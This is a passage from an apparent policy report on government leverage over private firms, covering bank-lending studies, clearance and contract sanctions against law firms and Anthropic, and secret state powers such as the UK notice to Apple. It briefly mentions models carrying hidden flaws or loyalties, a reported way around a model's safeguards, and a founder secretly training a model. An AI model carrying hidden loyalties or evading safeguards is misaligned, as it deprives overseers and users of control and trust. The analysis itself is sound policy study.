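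Comparing each bank with itself rules out the possibility that the strongest parties had taken over banks that already lent cheaply. Sapienza also allowed for lasting differences between borrowers. But the chairman's party changed at only four of the 36 banks, so she could not properly test what happened when a new party took over. The discounts may instead reflect a bank's old ties to a region where its chairman's party also happened to be strong. She also could not see how the borrowers voted, so the discounts may have gone to opponents as well as supporters.

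### German savings banks before county elections

Politicians on the boards of German savings banks must put the bank's interests first, as nominee directors must in London or Delaware. Most counties have one savings bank. County politicians sit on its board and credit committee, which vote on large or risky loans, and one of them usually chairs both.

Englmaier and Stowasser (2014), in *Electoral cycles in savings bank lending*, tested whether these banks lent more before county elections. The law fixes the election dates, which differ from state to state, so a bank cannot choose when it faces one. Englmaier and Stowasser could also compare savings banks with cooperative banks, which serve similar customers in the same places but have no politicians in charge. Ulm and Neu-Ulm, for example, face each other across the Danube but belong to different states, so in some years only one of them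 holds an election. Both cities have both kinds of bank.

The data covered 1,735 banks between 1987 and 2009. Before a county election, savings banks' outstanding loans were 2.1 per cent higher than they would otherwise have been. If a typical loan lasts three or four years, that means 6 to 8 per cent more new lending. Cooperative banks did not lend more before county elections, and savings banks did not lend more before state elections, when county politicians had little at stake. Higher demand from borrowers is therefore unlikely to explain the increase.

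The effect in euros is less certain. Englmaier and Stowasser put it at €56.9 million per bank, but the average savings bank in their data had about €1.33 billion in loans, and 2.1 per cent of that is about €28 million.

The extra lending was greatest, at 5.6 per cent of all loans, where one party had long dominated the county but now faced a close race. Counties with neither condition had hardly any extra lending. This fits the idea that incumbents ask most of a firm when they fear losing office and have enough control to get it. The loans also seem to have been worse than usual. Markgraf (2018), in *Politiker als Banker*, reports that the 2017 version of the study found lower profits and more defaults.

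*How politics influence state-owned banks* examined all 457 German savings banks from 1994 to 2006 and found that around elections they were less likely to close branches, lay off staff or merge. Their extraordinary spending, which includes support for local social and cultural events, also rose by more than 15 per cent on average.

*Electoral Cycles in Bank Lending Explained* examined who sat on the boards of 294 savings banks between 2006 and 2016. Banks were particularly likely to adjust their lending before elections if a politician chaired the board, politicians held many of the seats, or one party dominated. The effect came mainly from county-level chairs from the conservative party.

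This is the closest any of these studies comes to testing the effect of a politician's seat on a board, but selection is a problem here too. Politicians chaired more than 80 per cent of the boards in Markgraf's own data on about 300 savings banks. The few counties that let someone else chair the board may be places where politicians interfere less anyway.

The German evidence suggests that a legal duty to serve the bank did not keep electoral politics out of its lending. This need not mean that anyone broke the law. A board member who wanted to be re-elected could have honestly persuaded himself that a local builder deserved a loan. Or the managers, whom the board appoints, may have lent more without being asked (anticipatory compliance). Lending figures alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

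### Election-year jobs in France and Brazil

Politicians can also get favours from firms where they have no board seat. *The Cost of Political Connections* (Bertrand, Kramarz and colleagues, 2018) studied French companies whose chief executives had political connections. According to an earlier version of the study, *Politicians, Firms and the Political Business Cycle*, former members of government managed more than half of the assets traded on the French stock markets.

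In election years, the connected companies created more jobs, opened more plants and closed fewer, especially where the race was close. Companies run by former officials may differ from others in many ways, but most of those differences would not appear only in election years and mainly in contested areas, so this pattern is good evidence that the companies were trying to help politicians. It is weaker evidence that the chief executives caused this, since a company that already wanted to help politicians might have hired a former official for that reason.

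The companies seemed to get little in return. Bertrand and colleagues found little evidence that they received extra subsidies or tax exemptions, and the companies were less profitable than others. The earlier version found only limited signs that the favours followed party lines.

In Brazil, politicians influenced firms through loans. In *The Real Effects of Government-Owned Banks*, Carvalho (2013) found that just before competitive elections, manufacturers eligible to borrow from government banks hired more workers in politically attractive regions and borrowed more from those banks on favourable terms. Afterwards they grew more slowly in other regions, so politicians seem to have moved jobs rather than created them. The election calendar again helps to separate influence from selection, because long-standing differences between eligible firms and others would not alone explain why eligible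 firms hired in certain regions just before a close vote.

Both studies support the view that government board seats change little. The French companies helped politicians because of who ran them, and the Brazilian ones were borrowing from the government's banks. But neither study compared these companies with similar ones where the government also had a seat, so they can't show that a seat would have added nothing.

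Other studies are more favourable to state-owned banks. One economist, writing on a World Bank blog, examined the privatisation of several banks owned by Brazilian state governments. The evidence supported the theory that public banks help development more than it supported the theory that politicians distort their lending. Panizza built a new dataset on bank ownership for *State-Owned Commercial Banks* and found no evidence that state ownership is associated with slower growth. These results are compatible with the ones about elections, because a public bank could do some good for the economy over twenty years and still lend too much before every election.

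### Two findings about party clauses in China

The most favourable evidence for a state check comes from China, where state-owned companies had to write the Communist Party's role into their charters. *When does ownership matter?* examined 760 listed state-owned companies that did so between 2016 and 2020. It compared their results before and after the change with those of listed companies that had not changed their charters in this way.

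The companies did better on every measure. Their return on equity (profit as a percentage of shareholders' money) rose by about 1.6 percentage points relative to the other companies. The average return was 5.9 per cent. Productivity was 7.3 per cent higher, according to the study's introduction. The companies also applied for 13.4 per cent more patents, and their granted inventions rose by about 6 per cent.

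The reason may be that the party restrained managers who had been running state companies for their own benefit. After the change, more party committee members sat on boards, including the committees for audit, appointments and pay. Consistent with this explanation, spending on perks fell, independent directors missed fewer meetings, and auditors raised fewer objections to the accounts. Clauses giving the party a say over personnel seem to have mattered more than those about decisions.

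Selection bias is less of a problem here than in most studies because the government told state companies to change their charters. Those companies had not been improving faster than others beforehand, and their gains grew over time. But they could still choose when to make the change, and most of the comparison companies seem to have been private. If something else helped state companies or hurt private ones in those years, the results could reflect that rather than the clauses.

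The study used visits from the party's central inspectors to address the timing problem, because local companies could not schedule them. Local state companies did better after the inspectors came. However, the inspectors were looking for corruption, so managers may have behaved better out of fear of them, regardless of what the charter said.

Lin and her co-authors measured how share prices moved when companies amended their charters. Prices reacted more favourably at companies where the party already had a lot of influence, but fell when a company adopted clauses that let the party control personnel. So investors disliked the kind of clause that the other study found improved performance the most.

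Both findings could be right. Lin explains the share prices by arguing that a company with a party clause may get more from the state but gives up some control. A company the party already influences has less control left to lose. Shareholders in a state-owned company whose managers were wasting money might gain from closer supervision. A private company whose founder already watched costs would have less waste to cut, and the party might start choosing its managers.

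The studies also measured different things. Share prices reflect what investors expected in the days around an announcement, while profits and patents show what happened over the following years. Investors may have been too pessimistic, or they may have worried that the party would one day use its new rights in a costly way, which would not appear in the accounts until it happened. Higher profits could also come partly from state favours rather than better management.

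Lin reports that by the end of 2022, nearly 37 per cent of listed private companies had written a party committee into their articles, but less than 5 per cent had given it real power. That makes it hard to know whether the gains at state-owned companies would extend to a private AI firm. DeepSeek's founder, for instance, holds most of his company's shares, so it already has an owner who watches the managers.

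Older research on political control in China is less favourable. *When does ownership matter?* cites Fan, Wong and Zhang's 2007 study of politically connected chief executives as evidence that partly privatised state companies performed poorly after listing. The state may have put former officials in charge of companies that were already weak, which could explain some of the poor performance.

### What firms gain from political connections

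Firms would need little persuading to do favours for politicians who returned them. Bertrand and colleagues describe two well-known studies that suggest politicians often do. Fisman (2001) found that companies close to President Suharto of Indonesia lost market value when rumours spread that he was ill. The companies could hardly have caused the rumours, so the falls are a fairly clean measure of what investors thought his friendship was worth. Faccio (2006) found that a company's share price rose when a large shareholder or top officer entered politics.

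Close elections for governor in the United States allow a stricter test, because the winner is decided almost by luck. Companies whose directors know the winner should therefore be much like companies whose directors know the loser. In *Political Connections and Firm Value*, Do, Lee and Nguyen compared the two groups and found that a connection to the winner raised a company's value by 3.89 per cent. The gain was larger for small companies, for those that depended on outside finance, and in more corrupt states.

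This design deals well with selection, but it measures the value of having a friend in office, not the effect of having a director chosen by the government. It also can't show what, if anything, the company did for the governor. Still, a company that gains 4 per cent from a friendship has something to lose if the friendship ends, and an official can use that possible loss as leverage, much as he would use a veto.

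### How far this evidence reaches

None of these studies isolates the arrangement most relevant here, in which the law gives the government a minority seat on a private company's board to stop insiders from seizing power. The Italian banks belonged to the state. In Germany, the public bodies behind a savings bank choose two-thirds of its board, according to Markgraf, and the party clauses in China strengthened an owner that already had control. A single director at an AI firm would have much less power than any of these owners or public bodies and might change much less.

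The studies also measure outcomes that appear in records, mostly loans, jobs and plants. None of them examines officials' control of an AI model, and datasets like these would not record a favour such as a softened chatbot answer. Because such favours take little effort to grant, the effects of political influence could be larger than in banking, but nobody has measured them.

A statistical average is also better for detecting small favours that many firms do regularly than one serious abuse. German savings banks lent 2 per cent more before elections, which is a real distortion but much less serious than capture by officials. If one bank out of 500 had refused loans to every opponent of the county's leader, the average would barely have changed.

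There is even less evidence about the danger that state checks are meant to prevent. The closest evidence is the fall in spending on perks at Chinese state companies. That finding may not apply to AI firms, because a founder who is hiding a powerful model has far more at stake than a manager who spends company money on perks.

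## Clearances, contracts and release approvals used against disfavoured firms

In 2025 and 2026 the Trump administration took security clearances, contracts or access to customers away from several firms in which it had no seat or veto. These cases show how officials can punish an AI firm, though nobody has measured what they can get from one. One of the four views holds that officials don't need a seat to get what they want. If that is right, these firms should have given in, but only some did, and others went to court.

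### Who grants a clearance and why courts defer

A security clearance is the government's permission for a person to see classified information. Federal agencies can grant, suspend or revoke clearances under rules set by the president. A company that does classified work also needs a facility clearance, which depends partly on whether its senior managers hold personal clearances. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

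Courts rarely second-guess clearance decisions, mainly because of Department of the Navy v. Egan (1988). Thomas Egan lost his job at a submarine base after the Navy denied him a clearance over past convictions and a drinking problem. He appealed to the board that hears federal employees' complaints, but the Supreme Court held that the board could not decide for itself whether he was a security risk. The court said that nobody has a right to a clearance and that predicting who might give away secrets is a job for the executive branch. The ruling did not settle what happens when an official withdraws a clearance to punish someone for his opinions.

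A company that loses its clearances can lose far more than its classified work. A contractor that uses the company's staff or software on a secret project has to replace them. Clients with government contracts may also leave if they think officials will hold the connection against them. An official can therefore hurt a company by frightening its customers, even if the company sells almost nothing to the government.

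### The orders against four law firms

In March and April 2025 Trump signed orders against several large law firms. The orders suspended their lawyers' clearances, ended their federal contracts and barred their employees from federal buildings, according to the Associated Press's *Law firms urge appeals court to keep blocking Trump’s sanctions against them* (2026). Government contractors also had to disclose any business they did with the firms, which gave clients a reason to leave. CBS News' *Justice Department moves to drop defense of Trump's executive orders* describes the connection behind each of the four orders that went to court.

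| Firm | What Trump objected to | Order (2025) | Final ruling against it (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perkins Coie | It represented Hillary Clinton in the 2016 campaign and hired a research firm that retained the former spy Christopher Steele | 6 March | 2 May |
| Jenner & Block | It had employed Andrew Weissmann, who worked on the investigation of Russian meddling in the 2016 election | 25 March | 23 May |
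| WilmerHale | It had employed Robert Mueller, who led that investigation | 27 March | 27 May |
| Susman Godfrey | It represented Dominion Voting Systems against Fox News over false claims about the 2020 election | 9 April | 27 June |

In court the government gave other reasons for the orders, including racial discrimination at the firms and risks to national security. Four judges found the orders unconstitutional. Some compared the campaign to McCarthyism, according to WHIO's *Appeals court to hear arguments over Trump's orders*. Several firms said the orders would effectively have bankrupted them.

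At least nine other firms settled, promising a total of about $940 million of free legal work for causes that the administration supported. Paul Weiss, which Trump had already sanctioned, promised $40 million, and he withdrew the order against it. The other eight promised $100 million or $125 million each before he had signed any order against them. Their settlements come close to anticipatory compliance, although they bargained with the White House directly and knew what had happened to their rivals. Several of the firms that settled then lost prominent lawyers who saw the deals as capitulation.

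Officials got something of value from most of the firms they targeted without having an official inside any of them, but they did not gain control of the firms. Free legal work for veterans, for example, is a much smaller concession than handing over a client's files. It is harder to observe which clients these firms have since turned away because the president might object.

The government's appeals have moved slowly. In March 2026 the Justice Department told the appeals court in Washington that it was dropping them, then reversed that decision in less than a day. At a hearing in May its lawyer argued that the lower courts had ignored precedent on the president's authority over clearances. Paul Clement, representing the firms, replied that lawyers cannot represent clients properly "while walking on eggshells for fear of reprisals", the Associated Press reported. The court had apparently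 not ruled by 19 November, when Clement discussed a possible appeal to the Supreme Court, according to Simson (2026) in *Law Firm Exec Order Case Could Go To High Court*.

### Chris Krebs leaves SentinelOne

On the day he signed the Susman Godfrey order, Trump signed a memorandum against Chris Krebs. Krebs had led the federal cybersecurity agency until Trump dismissed him in November 2020, after he contradicted claims that the presidential election was rigged. The memorandum accused him of using his office to censor conservative opinions. It revoked his clearance, ordered an investigation of his time in government, and suspended the clearances of people at organisations connected with him, including SentinelOne, the cybersecurity company where he was an executive.

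SentinelOne did not sue. It promised to cooperate with any review and said it expected no material harm to its business because fewer than ten of its employees held clearances. A week after the memorandum, Krebs resigned, saying that this was his fight and not the company's. There is no public evidence that SentinelOne pushed him out or that the White House asked it to. But as long as he stayed, the president's dislike of him might also harm his colleagues and their customers.

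### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using a special version of Anthropic's model Claude in March 2025. Anthropic's terms barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision. That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two.

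Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill people unsupervised, and that existing surveillance law did not anticipate what AI can do. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The Pentagon held that the law should decide what the military may do with a tool, and that a supplier should have no veto. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic's leaders had told him that officials would have to phone the company in real time for permission to go beyond its limits. A commander could reasonably object to that requirement. Thayer (2026) also defends the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, arguing that it cannot plan around a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses.

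On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without limits. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created mainly to guard against sabotage, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused publicly on the 26th. The next day Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth then announced that nobody who did business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. The formal designations followed on 3 March.

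Agencies began to obey within hours. An official at the State Department wrote that staff should cancel everything with Anthropic "ASAP", and the Treasury and the Federal Housing Finance Agency announced they were ending all use of Anthropic's products. More than 100 corporate customers told Anthropic they had doubts about working with it. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026.

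The government's behaviour did not fit well with its warnings. Officials had threatened to compel Anthropic's services as essential and had labelled the company a danger, yet they kept negotiating for more of its products. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, and the National Security Agency reportedly began to use it.

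Armies normally decide how to use what they buy, so the demand for all lawful uses is not by itself evidence of capture by officials. But the demand concerned surveillance, one of the things a bad official would most want from an AI firm, and existing law may permit more surveillance than voters realise. Anthropic was still defending its limits in court in October. The Pentagon could replace Anthropic more easily than control it, because Hegseth had other suppliers. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal at about the time of the break with Anthropic.

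### Two courts reach different results

Hegseth had used two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can create the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct it covers | Sabotage, maliciously adding unwanted functions, or otherwise subverting a system | Sabotage, maliciously adding unwanted functions, extracting data, or otherwise manipulating a product |
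| Result | Unlawful (27 August 2026) | Upheld by two judges to one (25 September 2026) |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that officials had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech, and had denied it a chance to respond before punishing it. Michael set out the government's whole rationale in a four-page memorandum, writing that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also found that no statute allowed Hegseth to stop defence contractors from doing unrelated business with the company.

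The government replied that negotiating a contract is not protected speech, and that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused in silence. Its technical case changed during the lawsuit. Michael had warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation. But Anthropic showed that it cannot alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government offered no contrary evidence. The government then argued instead that a future version might contain hidden flaws.

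This danger is much like that of a hidden loyalty, which the Pentagon's tests of each new model might miss. But the argument applies to every AI supplier. The government conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other opaque model, and could only say that it no longer trusted Anthropic. Its examples were weak. In one, a commercial version of Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

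In Washington, the appeals court read the other statute much more broadly. Two of the three judges held that training Claude not to do certain things, as Anthropic does, amounts to manipulating a product. They wrote that the test depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", and said they had no reason to doubt its "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). They also rejected Anthropic's claims about free speech and due process. Trump had nominated both judges in the majority, and George H. W. Bush the dissenter.

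The two rulings are compatible because they concern different statutes, but they leave the officials' motive unsettled. Lin found that officials acted to punish a critic, while the Washington judges, reviewing the companion designation, found "ample support" for the Pentagon's security concerns.

Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling turns a law against hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). That seems only slightly exaggerated, since every AI firm trains its models to refuse some requests. The government opposed the petition on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks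 a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### Export controls and early looks at new models

The designation mostly threatened Anthropic's sales to the government and its contractors. Officials can do much more damage by stopping a company from selling its newest model to anyone. In June 2026, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Fable 5 and a second Anthropic model, which it later lifted. Officials cited a reported way around Fable's safeguards as the reason for the controls.

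The government may have been retaliating against Anthropic, which was suing it at the time, but nobody has proved this. A flaw that lets hackers use a powerful model would worry any government. OpenAI, which had a deal with the Pentagon, also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a preview at the government's request, so dislike of Anthropic is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

An order that June provided for voluntary government review of new models before release. A company may find it hard to refuse, because officials have hinted that they would use export controls again. Officials who review a model learn what it can do and tell the firm what they want changed. They might ask for a safeguard against cyberattacks, which would benefit the public, or for a political favour. No request for a political favour has come to light.

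Export controls are also harder to challenge in court than the designation was. The main export statute exempts most decisions made under it from the law that ordinarily lets courts strike down agency actions as arbitrary. A company could still claim that officials had violated its constitutional rights, but it would need evidence of their motive.

Even with powers like these, officials could gain from a veto inside the firm. A veto in the company's charter could last for years, whereas the controls on Fable were public and officials soon withdrew them.

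### How an official could unseat a director

Officials could use security clearances to influence who sits on an AI firm's board. The United States already requires some defence contractors with foreign owners to have a government security committee made up of directors who hold clearances, and the Pentagon's security agency must approve the outside directors. If an AI firm copied this arrangement and let its committee decide who can use an unreleased model, officials could influence those decisions by refusing to clear or approve particular directors.

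An official asks a five-member committee for a private copy, and it refuses by three votes to two. A month later, two of the three who refused lose their clearances. They remain directors, but they can no longer attend the committee or read its papers. When the official asks again, the committee agrees by two votes to one, without any shareholder vote.

The two directors could go to court, but under Egan a judge would be very reluctant to decide whether they were security risks. The four law firms had a stronger case, because Trump had suspended clearances for whole firms and had explained why he disliked them. If an official singled out one director and cited her foreign business contacts, the decision would be much harder to challenge. The board could appoint replacements, but they would need clearances too, and the same government would decide whether and when to grant them.

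The power to revoke clearances would do less to stop a founder from training a secret model. Officials could shut him out of classified work, but he needs no clearance to use his own company's computers. A firm could reduce the danger of officials abusing this power by requiring clearances only for access to classified material, and leaving decisions about its own models to a committee of directors who need no clearance. The committee would then know less about threats from foreign spies, but an official could not change its majority by revoking a clearance.

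### Whether the courts were an adequate remedy

The courts moved quickly at first. Judges temporarily blocked much of each law-firm order within a week and issued final rulings within three months. Lin suspended the measures against Anthropic 17 days after the company sued. An AI firm could probably survive delays of that length, although it might lose customers unwilling to wait for the outcome.

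In April, the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the second designation, although it thought Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). The judges did not want to manage the Pentagon's choice of AI suppliers during a war. The designation has therefore stayed in force since March. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that the government needed only one win to create risks for everyone who relies on Anthropic's models in federal work.

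Lin's injunction also has a gap. The government argued that she could not restrain the Federal Housing Finance Agency when it acts as conservator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and Anthropic did not contest this. The agency's formal control of the two mortgage companies may therefore still allow its director, who chairs both, to keep Claude out of them.

Courts also help only firms that sue. All nine law-firm settlements came before the first final ruling, but at least some came after a judge had blocked part of the Perkins Coie order. These firms employ some of the best litigators in the country, so they presumably knew they had a good chance of winning. They may have feared that clients would leave in the meantime, or that Trump would find another way to hurt them. WilmerHale fought its order and made no deal with the White House, and it later represented Anthropic against the Pentagon.

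Anthropic won in California largely because officials had announced their reasons on social media and put them in a memorandum. In another case in 2026, a federal appeals court rejected a retaliation claim by a government employees' union. The order the union challenged contained no hostile language, and the court did not consider insults in an accompanying sheet of talking points enough to support the claim. Lin's ruling leaves the Pentagon free to stop buying from Anthropic by lawful means. If Hegseth had let the contract lapse and said nothing, Anthropic would have had very little evidence of retaliation to present in court.

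## Secret and emergency powers to direct private companies

Several democracies let ministers or agencies order a company to do something and forbid it to tell anyone, which can help officials keep a dispute quiet. These powers support the view that government board seats change little, since officials can already command a firm in which the government owns nothing. They also create a problem for anyone who wants a state check inside the firm, because the directors meant to provide that check may never hear of the order.

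The table compares four sets of powers. National security letters are FBI demands for customer records. Section 702 directives, named after part of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, require American communications companies to help intelligence agencies monitor foreigners abroad. The other two come from Australian laws passed in 2018. One requires technology companies to assist investigators, and the other protects critical infrastructure such as power grids.

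| | US Defense Production Act | US letters and section 702 directives | UK Investigatory Powers Act notices | Australia's two laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | National defence, which covers many emergencies | Letter: a national security investigation. Directive: foreign intelligence | Ensuring that a company can help with warrants, or national security | Assistance: serious crime or national security. Infrastructure: a security risk or serious incident |
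| Scope | Serve government orders first; allocate materials, services and facilities | Letter: customer and billing records, not messages. Directive: help in collecting messages | Build or keep a means of access, including by removing encryption; take other steps for national security | Assistance: use or build a means of access, without a "systemic weakness". Infrastructure: act, stop acting, or let the signals agency step in |
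| Secrecy | No general ban on disclosure | Usually secret; a letter's recipient may tell a lawyer and people needed to comply | Secret unless the minister permits disclosure | Assistance: up to five years in prison for disclosure, with exceptions such as legal advice |
| Prior approval | No judge | Letter: a senior FBI official. Directive: a court approves the yearly rules, not each target | A Judicial Commissioner, who is a serving or former senior judge | No judge; the strongest powers need more than one minister |
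| Appeal | Ordinary courts | Letter: federal court. Directive: the secret surveillance court | Review by the minister, then a tribunal | Courts can review legality but not whether the order was wise |
| Expiry | Congress must renew most of the Act | The FBI reviews each letter's secrecy; Congress must renew section 702 | Two years, unless the minister renews or extends the notice | Assistance: usually up to 12 months. Incident powers: 20 days at a time |

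Lawmakers wrote most of the surveillance laws for telephone and internet companies, and it is unclear how far those laws apply to AI firms. A chatbot service that stores users' messages might well count as a communications service. None of these laws expressly lets an official order a firm to make its chatbot speak more favorably about him, but some are worded broadly. For example, a British national security notice can require a telecommunications operator to take whatever steps the minister considers necessary and proportionate for national security, if a Judicial Commissioner approves.

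### What the Defense Production Act can require

The US Defense Production Act gives the government two main powers to command companies. Under a priority order, a company must accept a government contract and fill it before its other work, as the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains. Under the allocation power, the government decides who gets scarce materials, services or facilities. The Pentagon might use a priority order to get an AI firm's computing power before other customers. With the allocation power, the government could also decide which of those customers got what was left.

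Presidents have mostly used the act for ordinary emergencies. AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026) lists the baby formula shortage of 2022, California's energy crisis and hurricane relief in Puerto Rico. The Pentagon's threat to use it against Anthropic raised the question of whether officials could force a company to change its product. Joel Dodge, a lawyer quoted by AP, said the government had never used the act to dictate a company's terms of service or to compel a product the company considered unsafe. The Commerce Department's rules also let a company reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet the company's regular terms of sale, or if the company does not supply the item. A court might therefore have to decide whether a model without its safeguards is the same product as the one the company sells.

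Congress has to keep renewing most of the Defense Production Act. In December 2025 it moved the expiry date to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026), and a House bill would add five years. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reported another payment, for a gas pipeline, three weeks after the September expiry date. The payment does not show whether the president could still issue new priority orders.

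The headline also points to another political use of the act, rewarding friends. Grabow (2026) argues in *The Defense Production Act* that administrations of both parties have stretched the meaning of national defence to subsidise industries they favour.

### Section 94 and fourteen years of silence

The British government was able to keep its orders to companies secret for a long time. Section 94 of the Telecommunications Act 1984 let a minister give telephone companies directions in the interests of national security or foreign relations. The minister had to lay a copy of each direction before Parliament unless he thought publishing it would harm those interests, and he could also forbid the company to reveal it.

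From 2001 the signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, used these directions to obtain phone and internet records in bulk, and the domestic security service, MI5, did the same from 2005. The records showed who contacted whom, when and from where, but not what people said. The government first admitted this in November 2015, when the home secretary, Theresa May, introduced a bill to replace the old powers.

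The campaign group Privacy International challenged the practice in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears complaints about surveillance. In 2016 the tribunal ruled that the bulk collection breached the right to privacy until the government admitted to it, partly because nobody outside government could know the rules. In 2018 it found that many of the foreign secretary's directions had also been unlawful, because they let GCHQ decide which data to demand, a decision Parliament had given to the minister.

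These rulings do not show that anyone used the records against political opponents. But if a minister had done so, customers could not have complained, because they did not know their telephone companies were handing over the data.

### The order to Apple

The *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* replaced section 94 with notices that a Judicial Commissioner must approve. One kind, a technical capability notice, requires a company to maintain the ability to help investigators who later bring a warrant. It can require the company to remove encryption it applied itself, and it can apply to companies abroad.

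In January 2025 the home secretary gave Apple such a notice. Apple offered an optional setting, Advanced Data Protection, which according to The Record keeps the encryption keys for iCloud storage on users' own devices. Apple therefore cannot read the files, even with a warrant. The notice reportedly required Apple to be able to produce them in readable form.

The public knows the details only through "assumed facts" that the tribunal used to discuss the law without confirming them. Computer Weekly's *Home Office ‘backdoor’ seeks worldwide access to Apple iCloud users’ data* reports that, on those facts, the order covered iCloud users everywhere, including those who had not turned on the extra protection. Officials still needed warrants for particular people or investigations to read users' files.

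The Washington Post broke the story on 7 February 2025, and The Times soon reported that Home Office sources had confirmed it. Later that month, Apple withdrew Advanced Data Protection from Britain. Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, wrote that she first learned of the matter from press reports, according to *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (Singh and Johnson, 2025).

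Apple took its case to the tribunal, and the government asked for the hearing to be left off the public list so that even its existence would be secret. The judges, Singh and Johnson, refused, calling a wholly secret hearing "a truly extraordinary step". In April 2025 they published the names of the parties and the subject of the case, but did not say whether the notice existed.

That August, Gabbard announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. But Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor* reports that in September the Home Office issued a new order limited to British users, and that in October the tribunal dismissed Apple's claim because circumstances had changed. Apple brought a second claim in July 2026.

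On 19 November 2026 the tribunal confirmed that the home secretary had given Apple a notice. The tribunal normally has to accept a minister's view of what would harm national security, unless that view is irrational or legally flawed. But the government's evidence was thin. A witness said that an investigation had found no official source for the press reports, but did not explain what the investigators had done. The government also produced no assessment showing that the April 2025 disclosures had done any damage (Administrative Court Blog, *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press*, 2026). The judges said that "anyone with even a passing interest" already knew about the order (Stanciuc, *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules*, 2026).

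The notice's contents remain secret, and Advanced Data Protection is still unavailable in Britain. The tribunal should decide in 2027 whether the notice is lawful. Digitec's *iCloud backdoor* reports that Apple argues, among other things, that the Act does not let ministers dictate which security features it offers and that the government did not consult it enough beforehand. If the current notice dates from September 2025, it will lapse in September 2027 unless the home secretary renews it or adds to it, possibly only months after the judgment.

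British officials also restricted whom Apple could talk to in the United States, according to a letter from two members of Congress quoted by the tribunal's judges, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026). The letter says Britain let Apple brief the US attorney general, the vice-president and their staff, but explicitly barred it from discussing the issue further with Congress.

### Who inside the company may know

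Under section 255 of the Act, a person who receives a notice, and anyone "employed or engaged" for that person's business, must not reveal it to "any other person" without the minister's permission. The section makes no exception for directors. A lawyer could argue that the company may tell its board because the notice goes to the company and the board is part of it, but a cautious executive would probably ask the minister first.

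Suppose the home secretary issues a notice ordering a British AI firm to maintain a way of reading users' chats. The chief executive, the head lawyer and two engineers know about it. A month later, the board considers encrypting all chats so that staff can't read them. The chief executive knows this would violate the notice but isn't allowed to say so, so he falsely tells the board that encryption would cost too much, and the board rejects the plan. If the home secretary had wanted to misuse this access to read opposition politicians' chats, the directors would have had no chance to object.

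A state-nominated director might know more than the chair. If he has a security clearance and the ministry has briefed him, he can quietly help vote down an encryption plan. He owes his duty to the company, but secrecy law may stop him from explaining his vote. The other directors will not know that he and the chief executive are both acting on a secret order.

In a similar case, Reuters reported in 2016 that Yahoo's chief executive had complied with a secret American demand to search all incoming email for certain information, and that the company's security team had not been told. The team, whose job was to notice intruders, reportedly found the program weeks later and at first thought hackers had broken in. The head of security resigned. Yahoo called the report misleading, and the case concerned the security staff rather than the board.

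Secrecy could also help a founder deceive his board. He could close off a group of servers, tell the directors that the law forbids him to explain, and train a model there for himself. The directors would struggle to demand proof, since a real order might forbid him to give it. A government could reduce this risk by letting the chair ask an independent commissioner whether a secret order covers a project. The commissioner would only need to answer yes or no.

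### The defence of these powers and the steel seizure of 1952

Investigators have a good reason to keep some orders secret. If a suspect learns that police can read messages on one company's service, he may switch to another. The News International's *UK tribunal confirms government order requiring access to Apple data* reports that, after the November ruling, a government spokesperson said Apple had for years helped police and intelligence agencies pursue criminals "in accordance with the law". The argument for secrecy is strongest for the names of suspects and weaker for the fact that a company has received a general order, as the tribunal's ruling shows.

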